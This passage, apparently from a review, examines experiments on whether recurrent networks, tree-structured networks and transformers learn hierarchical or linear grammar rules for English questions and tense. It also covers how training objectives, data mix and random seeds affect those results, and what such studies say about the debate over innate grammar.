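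On tense reinflection, the nine combinations almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, so by the two-task standard none of them had a hierarchical bias. McCoy and colleagues said it was unclear what bias explained the GRU's and SRN's preference on questions. A weak hierarchical bias could also have been present and been overridden on the tense task, where a network can follow the linear rule just by finding the nearest noun, but the experiment gives no evidence for one.

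### Why GRUs and LSTMs differ

Engineers often treat GRUs and LSTMs as interchangeable, so the gap between their scores on questions (0.78 and 0.05 with location-based attention) was unexpected. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it came from how the two units store numbers. An LSTM updates its memory, the cell state c, by the formula

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

Here f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1, and g is new information with values between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and g is 1 at every word, the memory goes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the network has a running count of the words. A GRU updates its state h by

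hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · h̃

where z is a gate and h̃ is new information. The two weights always add up to 1, so the result is an average of two numbers between −1 and 1 and can't leave that range. The researchers call this *squashing*. It makes counting harder, and a network that counts easily can keep track of word positions, which might make a linear rule easier to learn.

To test the idea, they built an LSTM with squashing, by dividing f and i by their sum, and a GRU without squashing, by giving the new information its own gate in place of 1 − z. With location-based attention, adding squashing raised the LSTM's median score on the withheld questions from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing it lowered the GRU's from 0.78 to 0.54. Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the GRU without squashing still scored higher than the LSTM with it, so squashing accounts for only part of the difference.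 Removing squashing also raised the GRU's accuracy on ordinary test sentences from 0.77 to 0.99, so the two GRUs had not learned the task equally well.

### Building in the tree

Squashing has no obvious connection with grammar, but the researchers also tested networks designed to process sentences hierarchically. The ON-LSTM (short for "ordered neurons") is an LSTM that updates its memory in a fixed order of priority, which is meant to make it group words into phrases without being told what the phrases are. It scored 0.05 on both tasks, much like an ordinary LSTM, so a design intended to produce a bias can fail to do so.

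The last architecture, a tree-structured GRU, was given each sentence's *parse tree*, which shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger ones. It combines word representations in the order given by the tree, so that "my" and "yak" first form a noun phrase, until it has one representation for the whole sentence. Its decoder then splits that representation until it reaches single words. This network scored 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense, and it produced 69% of the withheld questions exactly, while the other networks in the 2020 study produced close to none.

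The encoder and decoder both had to be tree-structured. With a tree-structured encoder and an ordinary decoder, the network scored 0.13 on questions. With an ordinary encoder and a tree-structured decoder, it scored 0.90 on questions but failed on the ordinary test sentences, so we can conclude little from the high score. The decoder's tree is also a substantial hint, because it fixes the shape of the correct question before the network produces any words.

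McCoy and colleagues checked whether the tree-structured network could learn a linear rule, since its preference would be trivial if it could not. They trained it and an ordinary GRU on data that unambiguously supported one rule. Both networks learned either question rule with 100% first-word accuracy. On tense, the tree-structured network reached 99% on either rule and the ordinary GRU reached 91%. Each network could therefore learn both rules, and their preferences differed only when the data were ambiguous.

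Two more experiments separated the effects of tree-shaped computation and the grammatical information in the tree. In one, the researchers replaced the correct trees with uniform ones that always join a word to everything on its right, and the scores fell to 0.05 on questions and 0.07 on tense. In the other, they gave an ordinary GRU the correct phrases as brackets in its input and output, and it scored 0.35 on questions and 0.00 on tense. Only the combination of tree-shaped computation and correct trees produced a preference for the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

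Children, unlike these networks, learn many constructions at once, and clear evidence about one might help with another. The researchers therefore trained a GRU without attention on both tasks together, leaving one task ambiguous and including examples in the other that showed its hierarchical rule. The score rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 on ambiguous questions and from 0.04 to 0.17 on ambiguous tense. They then rewrote the tense sentences with auxiliaries ("did read", "do read") to make them more like the question data. The score on ambiguous tense rose to 0.99, while the score on questions fell back to 0.01.

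The jump probably doesn't mean the network transferred a general principle from questions to tense. The question data included sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which already show that an auxiliary agrees with the subject, not the nearest noun. Once the tense sentences had auxiliaries, the network had in effect seen the answers the researchers meant to withhold. McCoy and colleagues pointed this out and called the apparent transfer "likely spurious".

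### Transformers

The 2020 study left out the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer has no recurrent unit and uses attention to relate all the words of a sentence to one another. By then, transformers trained on large amounts of text did well on tests of English grammar, but that text might have taught them the hierarchical rules directly. Petty and Frank (2021) ruled this out in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* by training small transformers from random weights on ambiguous data. They compared these transformers with GRUs and LSTMs on four tasks, with ten seeds for each network.

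On question formation, the transformers' median first-word score was 0.03%, the lowest of any architecture tested, and it hardly varied between seeds. On tense reinflection, the transformers and the recurrent networks all favored the linear rule. The third task was to negate a sentence. In "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", "not" belongs in the main clause ("the bird will not sing"), but every type of network overwhelmingly negated the first verb instead.

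In the fourth task, networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas that show who did what to whom. In "the boy by the king sees himself", "himself" refers to the boy under the hierarchical rule and to the king under a linear rule that picks the nearest noun. Transformers and GRUs mostly picked the king, but LSTMs without attention had a median hierarchical score of 65.8%, although they had almost always followed the linear rule in McCoy and colleagues' question and tense tasks. A researcher who had used only this task might have credited LSTMs with a hierarchical bias, which supports the decision to require more than one task.

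Petty and Frank found no evidence that the transformer architecture favours hierarchical rules. They attributed the grammatical successes of large transformers mainly to the size of their training sets.

### What researchers believed in 2020, and what changed

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network needs sentence structure built into its architecture to generalise as people do, at least if it learns from text alone. Since their only successful network had received correct parse trees, they suggested that children also have biases about which trees to build. These biases need not be innate knowledge of grammar, because a child might work out the phrases from the rhythm of speech or from meaning. They also cautioned that children may share what they learn between constructions more than networks do, may hear some questions that distinguish the possible rules, and have information that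 the training sentences lacked.

The evidence supported this conclusion for the networks and training methods tried until then, but later experiments showed that built-in structure isn't necessary. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary transformers of medium depth usually came to follow the hierarchical rule on both the same question and tense datasets if trained long enough. Researchers also traced differences in outcome to the training data, as in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), and to pretraining on ordinary text.

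The training objective matters too. The networks in the 2020 and 2021 studies learned to predict only the output sentence. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that transformers preferred hierarchical rules much more consistently when they learned to predict every word, including those of the input. Petty and Frank's 0.03% therefore can't be generalized to transformers trained on other objectives.

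Architecture can still matter under the newer training methods. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a *stack* to small transformers and trained them to predict every word, without parse trees. A stack is a memory from which the network can read only the most recently stored item. This suits nested phrases because the network can store the subject, read through a relative clause, and then return to the subject. In the design that worked best on questions, the stack keeps a weighted mixture of many possible analyses of the sentence, so the network doesn't have to commit to one.

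Averaged over five runs, this network gave the complete correct question a probability of 32%, compared with 0.5% for the same kind of transformer without a stack. On the first word alone, the two were much closer, at 73% and 65%. Scoring only the first word therefore makes the transformer without a stack appear to prefer the hierarchical rule. But it gave complete questions that follow the linear rule a probability of 11%, compared with 0.5% for the correct ones.

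The stack didn't produce the same preference on tense reinflection. On the original dataset, the network made the main verb agree with its subject 6% of the time and with the nearest noun 94% of the time. On an easier version, in which every verb is a form of "do", the figures were 48% and 52%. DuSell and Cotterell describe their networks as generalising more as people do. They have good evidence for this on question formation, but the network with the stack doesn't meet the two-task standard for a hierarchical bias.

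## Why does the same network generalise differently across runs, datasets and training time?

A network can answer every ordinary test sentence correctly throughout training while its answers to the conflict sentences keep changing, so accuracy on ambiguous examples does not show when it switches between the linear and hierarchical rules. For *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained 50 copies of one transformer on McCoy and colleagues' question data, changing only the seed. All 50 reached perfect accuracy on ordinary questions and kept it, but their scores on the conflict questions differed widely, and some fluctuated until training ended.

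### Training past perfect accuracy

Researchers often stop training when accuracy on held-out ordinary examples stops improving, a practice called *early stopping*. Murty and colleagues trained past this point, running all their networks for 300,000 steps and adjusting the weights slightly at each one. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers (the stages through which a transformer processes its input) on the question and tense datasets, with ten seeds for each depth.

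When early stopping would have ended training, networks of the best depth averaged below 40% on the conflict questions and below 50% on the conflict tense sentences. By the end of training, they averaged almost 90% and almost 80%. Murty and colleagues called this delayed change *structural grokking*, after *grokking*, in which networks memorise a set of arithmetic examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. In structural grokking, the network already handles new sentences of the familiar kind, and later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar ones.

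Depth mattered as much as training time. Most seeds eventually passed 80% on the conflict set at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest and deepest networks. Murty and colleagues then looked for a property that would identify the best depth. Weight size and the concentration of attention on a few words did not, because both grew during training at every depth. A better measure estimated how closely a network that processes words along a tree, like McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured GRU, could reproduce the transformer's computation. It was highest at the depth that generalised best. However, the trees that best matched the networks' computations came close to the correct parse trees at every depth, so a network could have roughly correct trees without learning the hierarchical rule.

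### Predicting every word

Murty and colleagues attributed Petty and Frank's opposite result to early stopping and to networks that were too shallow. Ahuja and colleagues noticed another difference, in the *training objective*, which determines the predictions that count towards the loss. Take the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and the question made from it. With punctuation and a marker that requests a question, the pair is a sequence of 21 words and symbols, s₁ to s₂₁. Murty and colleagues used the *language modelling* objective, under which the network predicts all of them:

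loss = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to 21

Petty and Frank used the *sequence-to-sequence* objective, which sums the loss from i = 12 onward, so it penalises the network only for errors in the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others. The first used the same kind of network as language modelling but scored it only on the output words. The second trained the network to choose the question's first auxiliary from a list, and the third trained it to fill in blanked-out auxiliaries. They tested each objective on five tasks, including forming questions in English and German, changing tense, and turning active sentences into passive ones. They ran five seeds for each combination of objective and task.

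Nearly every combination reached about 100% on ordinary test sentences, but only language modelling also scored well on the conflict sets of all five tasks. It averaged roughly 75% on English questions and on tense, where some seeds reached 100% and others did not. The sequence-to-sequence networks did well on tense but poorly elsewhere, and the researchers suspected that even on tense they had not learned the hierarchical rule. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule on questions when trained on language modelling, but not with sequence-to-sequence training. McCoy and colleagues compared architectures using the sequence-to-sequence objective, so their results may differ under another objective.

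These results weaken the claim that early stopping explains Petty and Frank's finding. Ahuja and colleagues also trained their sequence-to-sequence networks for 300,000 steps, and on questions they tried depths from 2 to 16 layers, but none matched the language modelling score. The closest result came from training a single network with a loss that counts only the output words. With 12 layers, this setup averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds generalised perfectly. On German questions and passives, some versions of it did as well as language modelling, so a network doesn't always have to be trained to predict the input to generalise this well.

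### Two rules in one network

The gradual change from one rule to the other could mean that the network rewrites its linear rule, or that it develops a second rule alongside the first. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by *pruning* a trained question-forming transformer, switching off some of its 48 attention heads without altering any weights. They searched for one set of heads that would answer the conflict questions by the hierarchical rule, and for another that would get ordinary questions right but every conflict question wrong.

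After 15,000 training steps, the whole network scored 30% on the conflict set, but both searches succeeded, finding one set of heads that scored 100% and another that scored 0%. The researchers repeated the search at earlier points and found heads that implemented the linear rule at about 6,000 steps and heads that implemented the hierarchical rule at about 9,000, when the whole network still scored 5%. At eight examples per step, 6,000 steps is less than half of the first pass through the 100,000 training examples. Both sets of heads could still be found for most of training, even after the network's own answers followed the hierarchical rule.

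The search might assemble a rule out of parts that the network does not use together, because the researchers gave it the answers to 100 conflict questions and 48 heads allow 2⁴⁸ possible selections. They checked for this in two ways. The search found neither rule in networks with random weights. It also found no linear rule in networks whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, even after the researchers tried 128 search settings. When the extra examples fit only the linear rule, it found no hierarchical one. This is good evidence that ambiguous data lead to both rules in the same network. The account is incomplete because the search usually found neither rule in transformers with one head per layer, although those networks scored about 70% on the conflict set.

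### Is the hierarchical grammar simpler?

The linear rule looks simpler, since it only requires finding the first auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues argued that this changes when a network has to predict whole sentences. They supported this with Perfors and colleagues' Bayesian method, which multiplies a prior that is higher for shorter grammars by a likelihood that is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely.

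One grammar makes each verb agree with its subject, and another makes it agree with the nearest noun. Both were scored on the sentence patterns they share, where a pattern is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". Two more grammars were added for comparison, one that lists every observed pattern and one that allows words in any order. The table gives logarithms, so the first two columns add up to the third. The best grammar is the one with the number closest to zero.

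| Grammar | Log prior (120 patterns) | Log likelihood (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Verb agrees with nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar fits the data slightly worse than the linear one but is much shorter (38 rules against 63), because a linear grammar builds a sentence one word at a time and can't reuse phrases. With 12 patterns there is less repetition, so reusing phrases saves less, and the grammar that allows any order scores best.

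Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on sentences made from each set. On conflict sentences, those trained on 120 patterns made the main verb agree with its subject almost every time, and those trained on 12 did so about half the time. A network could also get the main verb right by making every verb agree with the first noun, so the researchers checked all the verbs in each sentence. That shortcut would get every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the networks did substantially better.

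The transformers behaved as the Bayesian scores predicted in both cases, but two cases from the same agreement task are limited evidence. Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain such grammars. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity does not explain why networks start with the linear rule, or why runs on the same data end differently. The score depends only on the data and the prior, so it is the same for every seed.

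### Sentences that change the rule

Qin and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, starting with McCoy and colleagues' copying task. A sentence such as "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is *centre-embedded*, because a clause stands between the subject and its verb. In a *right-branching* sentence, such as "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues kept the ambiguous questions unchanged and trained 50 seeds on each of three versions of the dataset, which had no copying examples, only right-branching sentences to copy, or only centre-embedded ones.

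The sentences that the networks were trained to copy determined which rule they applied to the withheld questions, although all the networks got 100% on ordinary questions. Without centre-embedded sentences to copy, no network learned the hierarchical rule, whatever its random seed. Networks that copied only centre-embedded sentences strongly favoured that rule.

Networks that failed to learn the hierarchical rule did not always learn the linear one. When all the copied sentences were right-branching, networks scored about 25% on the conflict questions, as expected from choosing randomly among the four auxiliaries. When 1% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the score dropped to 0%, as expected from consistently applying the linear rule. Mixing 1% of right-branching sentences into copying data that were otherwise centre-embedded made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical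 rule.

The effect of the copied sentences may also explain why the training objective matters. In "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second auxiliary must agree with "unicorn". A language model has to predict that auxiliary the first time the sentence appears, whereas a sequence-to-sequence network receives the sentence as input and can copy the auxiliary from it. This explanation fits both studies, though neither tested it directly.

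Tense sentences allowed a cleaner comparison because they can be centre-embedded and still ambiguous. "The keys to the cabinets are here" and the centre-embedded "the keys that unlock the cabinets are here" both fit either rule, since "keys" and "cabinets" are both plural. Qin and colleagues dropped the copying task and varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on conflict sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here" and around chance on centre-embedded conflict sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to succeed on both. The mix of sentence types changed the preference even though no training example favoured either rule for the main verb.

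In a further experiment with 30 seeds, two types of embedded clause both led networks to clearly prefer the hierarchical rule. The preference was stronger with clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", whose subject is the subject of the whole sentence, than with clauses like "that the bear uses".

An experimenter can keep the ambiguous examples fixed and still change which rule the network learns by changing the other sentences in the training set. The network's score on the conflict set therefore depends on the whole training set, and attributing it to the architecture's bias alone leaves out much of the cause.

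All of these experiments used small artificial languages. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used natural text from Wikipedia to test whether evidence about one language affects the rule a network learns for another. The researchers trained transformers on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a first language, then on English text with the sentences that distinguish the hierarchical agreement rule from the linear one removed. The first-language text included such sentences for only one of the two groups of networks.

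In their main test, the network chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, so chance is 50%. With German as the first language, the evidence raised the score from 52.8% to 54.5%, and with Japanese from 51.2% to 51.8%. When the first language was also English, the score rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%, which suggests that later ambiguous training can weaken a preference that earlier evidence supports. Even the English benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the two English texts separate sets of word codes. On a second, smaller test, German evidence lowered the score by 2.5 points, so the effects across languages are small and weakly supported.

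### Runs that settle and runs that swing

In the original question data, about half the examples are copies, and these include both right-branching and centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues found that every run on these data scored 0% on the conflict set at the time the training loss levelled off. The scores then began to rise, often with large swings. To measure the swings, the researchers tested each network every 2,000 steps and computed the *total variation* of its conflict-set score:

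TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Accₜ is the score at test point t, and |T| is the number of test points. The formula gives the average size of the change from one test to the next. Total variation is zero if the score stays at 0% or at 100%, and high if it jumps back and forth.

Qin and colleagues then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixes of right-branching and centre-embedded copying sentences. In every mix, the runs with low total variation ended at either 0% or 100%, and the runs that swung the most applied neither rule consistently. When one type of sentence dominated, the stable runs usually settled on the matching rule. When 10% of the sentences were right-branching, the stable runs split between the two rules. They concluded that structural grokking results from competition between the two types of sentence. In their account, a network trained without this competition adopts one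 rule at once and keeps it.

The number of different sentence structures in the data affected stability as well. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct parse trees among the copied sentences, all of them centre-embedded, and again trained 50 seeds on each dataset. They said that a run had committed to a rule if it finished above 95% or below 5% on the conflict set, and found three ranges:

- With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks committed to no rule. Networks trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences of that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest.
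- With roughly 5 to 20 trees, the conflict-set scores swung.
- With 50 or more trees, the networks reliably committed to the hierarchical rule.

The same three ranges appeared when 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, except that the most varied data led to the linear rule. Variety therefore helped networks adopt a rule, and the most common sentence type determined which one. The result also limits the claim about stable runs, because a steady conflict-set score does not show that a network has adopted a rule unless the training data are varied enough to prevent memorisation.

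Ahuja and colleagues' Bayesian comparison used datasets with 12 and 120 sentence patterns, which would fall in the unstable and reliable ranges of Qin and colleagues' counts, respectively. The tasks differ, so the thresholds may not carry over, but the averages near 50% with 12 patterns could come from too little variety, regardless of which grammar is simplest. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports a related effect in a test with no competing rule. Adding adjectives, plurals and longer phrases to the nouns in training raised accuracy on one held-out sentence structure from near zero to about 80%, but on another, with relative clauses inside the subject, only from 0% to 1.8%.

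### One seed, one checkpoint, one average

In this example with invented numbers, four runs of the same network differ only in their seed. The researcher measures each run's conflict-set score at five *checkpoints*, which are copies of the network saved at different times in training. Every run gets 100% on ordinary test sentences at every checkpoint.

| Run | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average over checkpoints |
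|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Average over runs | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Taken alone, runs A and B would suggest opposite preferences, and the conclusion from run C would depend on whether training stopped at checkpoint 4 or 5. The average over runs stays at 50% from the second checkpoint on, as if the network had no preference, although only two runs are undecided and the other two follow opposite rules without exception. Murty and colleagues counted, for each depth, the runs that ever pass 80%. The same count here gives three out of four, including run C, which ends at 10%.

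Researchers can't use accuracy on ordinary examples to choose a checkpoint. When Mueller and Linzen (2023) fine-tuned pretrained transformers on the question task in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, the networks generally reached 100% on ordinary sentences at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, so the researchers averaged the conflict-set score over all checkpoints. This avoids choosing a favourable checkpoint, but it would give runs C and D the same score even though they end at opposite extremes.

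The number of seeds limits what a study can rule out. If an objective led networks to learn the hierarchical rule in one run out of five on average, five runs would all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Apart from language modelling and a few other successes, Ahuja and colleagues found that none of five seeds generalised perfectly under the objectives they compared. For any single combination of task and objective, this is weak evidence that no seed would. Their evidence is stronger for English questions, where they repeated the test across many network sizes.

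Differences this large between seeds also occur in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the word error rates of six seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings from the same source as the training data, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another source. A seed's result on the first set did not predict its result on the second.

Even fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained very small transformers on arithmetic problems and counted how many of them grokked. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the overall proportion that grokked did not detectably change. Three effects that Ootani had seen in single runs, including an apparent harmful effect of using a graphics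 processor, disappeared in comparisons across many seeds. This evidence comes from one preprint on a different task.

Researchers who report only an average over seeds treat the differences between seeds as noise, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the split between runs was a finding about the data. They could see it because they plotted the final score of each of the 50 runs against its total variation, which separated the runs that had settled on a rule from those that happened to be near 0% or 100% when training stopped.

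## Can networks settle the debate over innate grammar?

Networks could settle part of it. Chomsky's argument depends on the claim that no learner could infer the hierarchical rule from a child's input without some built-in grammar. A single network that did this without built-in grammar would refute the claim for that rule. It would not show how children learn the rule, because they may have innate knowledge even if they could in principle learn the rule without it. A network's failure proves much less, since another network, or the same one with different training, might succeed, as ordinary transformers eventually did on McCoy and colleagues' sentences.

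Tal Linzen, one of McCoy's co-authors, argues for such experiments in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018). Theories of innate grammar rely on intuitions about what children could learn. These intuitions may be unreliable because it is hard to predict which other sentences might help a learner with a given construction. Linzen also asks whether a proposed innate constraint would help a learner, which researchers can test by building the constraint into a network.

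### What a fair test requires

A network's success counts against innate grammar only if its input resembles a child's. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, estimate that the most effective language models learn from roughly a thousand times as many words as a typical child hears. That much text probably includes many of the questions that distinguish the two rules, so a model's success tells us little about whether a child's input is enough to learn the correct one. The kind of text matters too. Sentences average about 25 words in Wikipedia and about five in transcripts of speech to children.

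The training text should also leave out the deciding questions, which linguists call *direct evidence*. Otherwise, a network's success may only mean that a few such questions are enough, as Pullum and Scholz suspected. *Indirect evidence* consists of other kinds of sentences that might still help, such as statements in which a verb agrees with a distant subject.

Researchers also need to know the network's biases. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) collects passages from earlier papers that treat networks as unbiased learners whose success would count against innate syntax. But every network has biases. Nobody would use McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network as evidence against innate grammar, because the researchers supplied it with the correct parse trees. An ordinary network might have a weaker, unidentified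 bias in the same direction.

### Networks trained on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcribed conversations with children from the CHILDES database. The North American English transcripts contained 9.6 million words after the researchers removed the children's own utterances, and they used 90% of these for training. American children hear an estimated 10 to 33 million words by age three, so the networks' input was slightly below that range. Nearly all yes/no questions in ordinary speech fit both rules, so the text was close to ambiguous without any filtering.

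The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word, using ten seeds for each. Both did better than a *5-gram model*, which predicts each word from the four before it. The LSTMs had an average *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 20.05, compared with 19.69 for the transformers and 24.37 for the 5-gram model. On each of 24 other grammatical tests, most of the networks chose the correct sentence more than 90% of the time.

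For the conflict cases, the researchers made six questions from each statement by moving either auxiliary to the front and then deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. From "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the hierarchical rule gives "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?". Both types of network most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. The correct question was the second-rarest choice. Only the correct question and "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", an error that children make, always treat the main auxiliary as the one to move. Together, these two questions made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', below the 33% expected from random choice.

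The networks' most common output therefore does not follow the linear rule either, since that rule would also delete the first auxiliary. Deleting it leaves "who seen", an unlikely pair of words, and the networks may have avoided that pair without using any rule about questions. Kam and colleagues had found the same weakness in earlier models.

A grammatical rule relates a question to a statement, so Yedetore and colleagues also trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from speech to children. The networks almost always produced the right first word on ordinary examples. On statements such as "a boy who is playing can try", both the LSTMs and the transformers followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training them first on the whole child-directed text made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

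The choice of word also depended on the particular auxiliaries, as it had in Frank and Mathis's network. With some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually chose the first one. With other pairs, they usually chose the same auxiliary regardless of its position, or a word that was not in the statement.

Yedetore and colleagues concluded that good prediction of child-directed speech does not guarantee human-like generalisation. They also thought their results favoured the stronger view that a learner needs a hierarchical bias. They argued that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners available, so these networks would probably have found any clear evidence in the text. But a network can predict words well without being good at using evidence about grammar. Qin and colleagues' networks, for instance, needed centre-embedded sentences to learn the hierarchical rule, and such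 sentences are probably scarce in speech that averages five words per sentence. The networks also had no access to meaning, intonation, or what the speakers could see, all of which might help a child.

### Four phenomena at a child's scale

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench, named after the "poverty of the stimulus hypothesis", to test several of the linguists' standard cases in the same way. Each item is a *minimal pair*, two similar sentences of which only one is grammatical, and a model passes if it finds the grammatical one more predictable. There are 500 pairs for each of nine subtypes, which belong to four phenomena:

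- **Question formation** contrasts "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" with "Did the man who the boy see will leave?".
- **Islands** are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding** determines whom a word like "herself" refers to. After "The boy said the girl likes", a speaker can add "herself" but not "himself".
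- ***Wanna*** can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?".

Estimates of how much a child hears by the age of five run from 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues made training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words to cover most of this range. They also made a set of 100 million words to represent what a child has heard by early adolescence. In the three smaller sets, about three-quarters of the words come from transcribed speech, including film subtitles, and the rest from simple written text.

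At each of the three smaller sizes, the researchers removed every sentence they could identify as direct evidence for question formation or binding. A second version included such sentences at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding. A manual check of the filtered text found no direct evidence for question formation among 1,000 candidates, and six examples for binding among another 1,000. A third version used Wikipedia text of the same size.

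The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the grammatical sentence, averaged over three seeds for the transformers. Chance is 50%.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M words, evidence removed | Transformer, 50M, evidence removed | Transformer, 50M, evidence put back | Transformer, 100M, unfiltered | 5-gram model, 50M, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
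| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. This is weak support for the claim that they had learned rules about sentence structure. The 5-gram model, which cannot represent a clause, did better than the transformers on question formation at all three sizes of filtered training data. It also did well on *wanna*, perhaps because "who do you wanna laugh" fits in its five-word window.

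The binding average combines two subtypes with different results. At 50 million words with the direct evidence removed, the transformers scored 80% on pairs like the one about the boy and the girl, where "herself" also matches the nearest noun. They scored 50% on pairs with a possessor inside the subject, as in "the girl's dad likes himself".

The island scores are the best evidence for learning without built-in grammar, because the transformers scored well above the 5-gram model and improved with more data. But on one of the three island subtypes, which concerns question words inside relative clauses, they averaged only 37% to 44% at the three filtered sizes.

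Linguists had argued for decades about how often children hear the deciding questions, but restoring this direct evidence at its natural rate made no consistent difference to these networks. One reason, Yang and colleagues suggest, is that the filter also removes complex sentences, which might make the remaining text easier to learn from. Still, the test cannot show that the input is too poor for a general learner if the learner does not benefit from direct evidence. GPT-2, an older model with the same design as the larger transformers, scored 78.7% on question formation after training on 40 gigabytes of text. The design can therefore learn the contrast when it has far more text than a child.

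Yang and colleagues also conclude that child-like text is better than Wikipedia for binding, question formation and *wanna*, but their averages for question formation show the opposite. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0%, higher than those trained on child-like text at every size, and the same was true of the LSTMs.

### Comparing the networks with children

Yang and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of children in earlier studies. In those studies, accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% between ages four and four and a half to 89.4% at about six. The transformers reached only about 75% after training on 100 million words, more than a six-year-old is likely to have heard. On the island subtype involving relative clauses, children's accuracy rose from 55.3% at ages three to four to 92.5% at ages four to five.

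The researchers warn that the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The children spoke or acted out their answers, while the networks compared two written sentences. On question formation, this makes the networks look more like children than they are. The children's scores of 38% and 80% come from Crain and Nakayama's study, where none of the errors followed the linear rule. In PoSH-Bench, the wrong option is always the linear-rule question, so a network that scored 54% chose the linear rule nearly half the time, while a child who scored 38% showed no sign of it.

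### Adding biases by hand

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of giving a small transformer a bias that might help it learn from 10 million words. They trained three seeds for each:

- One version first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets, which gives practice with hierarchical patterns but no information about English.
- Another learned to direct its attention according to each sentence's parse tree, which a separate program had worked out. This is the strongest of the three biases.
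- The last started with a preference for nearby words, to imitate a young child's limited memory. The penalty for looking back at a word was its distance multiplied by 0.6ᵗ, where t is the number of completed passes through the text, so after nine passes it had fallen to about 1% of its original strength.

On three general grammar benchmarks, the version guided by parse trees did best, followed by those with the fading preference for nearby words. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. Parse trees helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where combining bracket training with the memory limit helped. This bears on Linzen's question, since a bias can improve a learner's grammar in general without helping much with the cases linguists use to argue for innateness. The experiment covered only one network size and one way of building in each bias,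 so another way of building in the same bias might work better.

### Learning from related sentences

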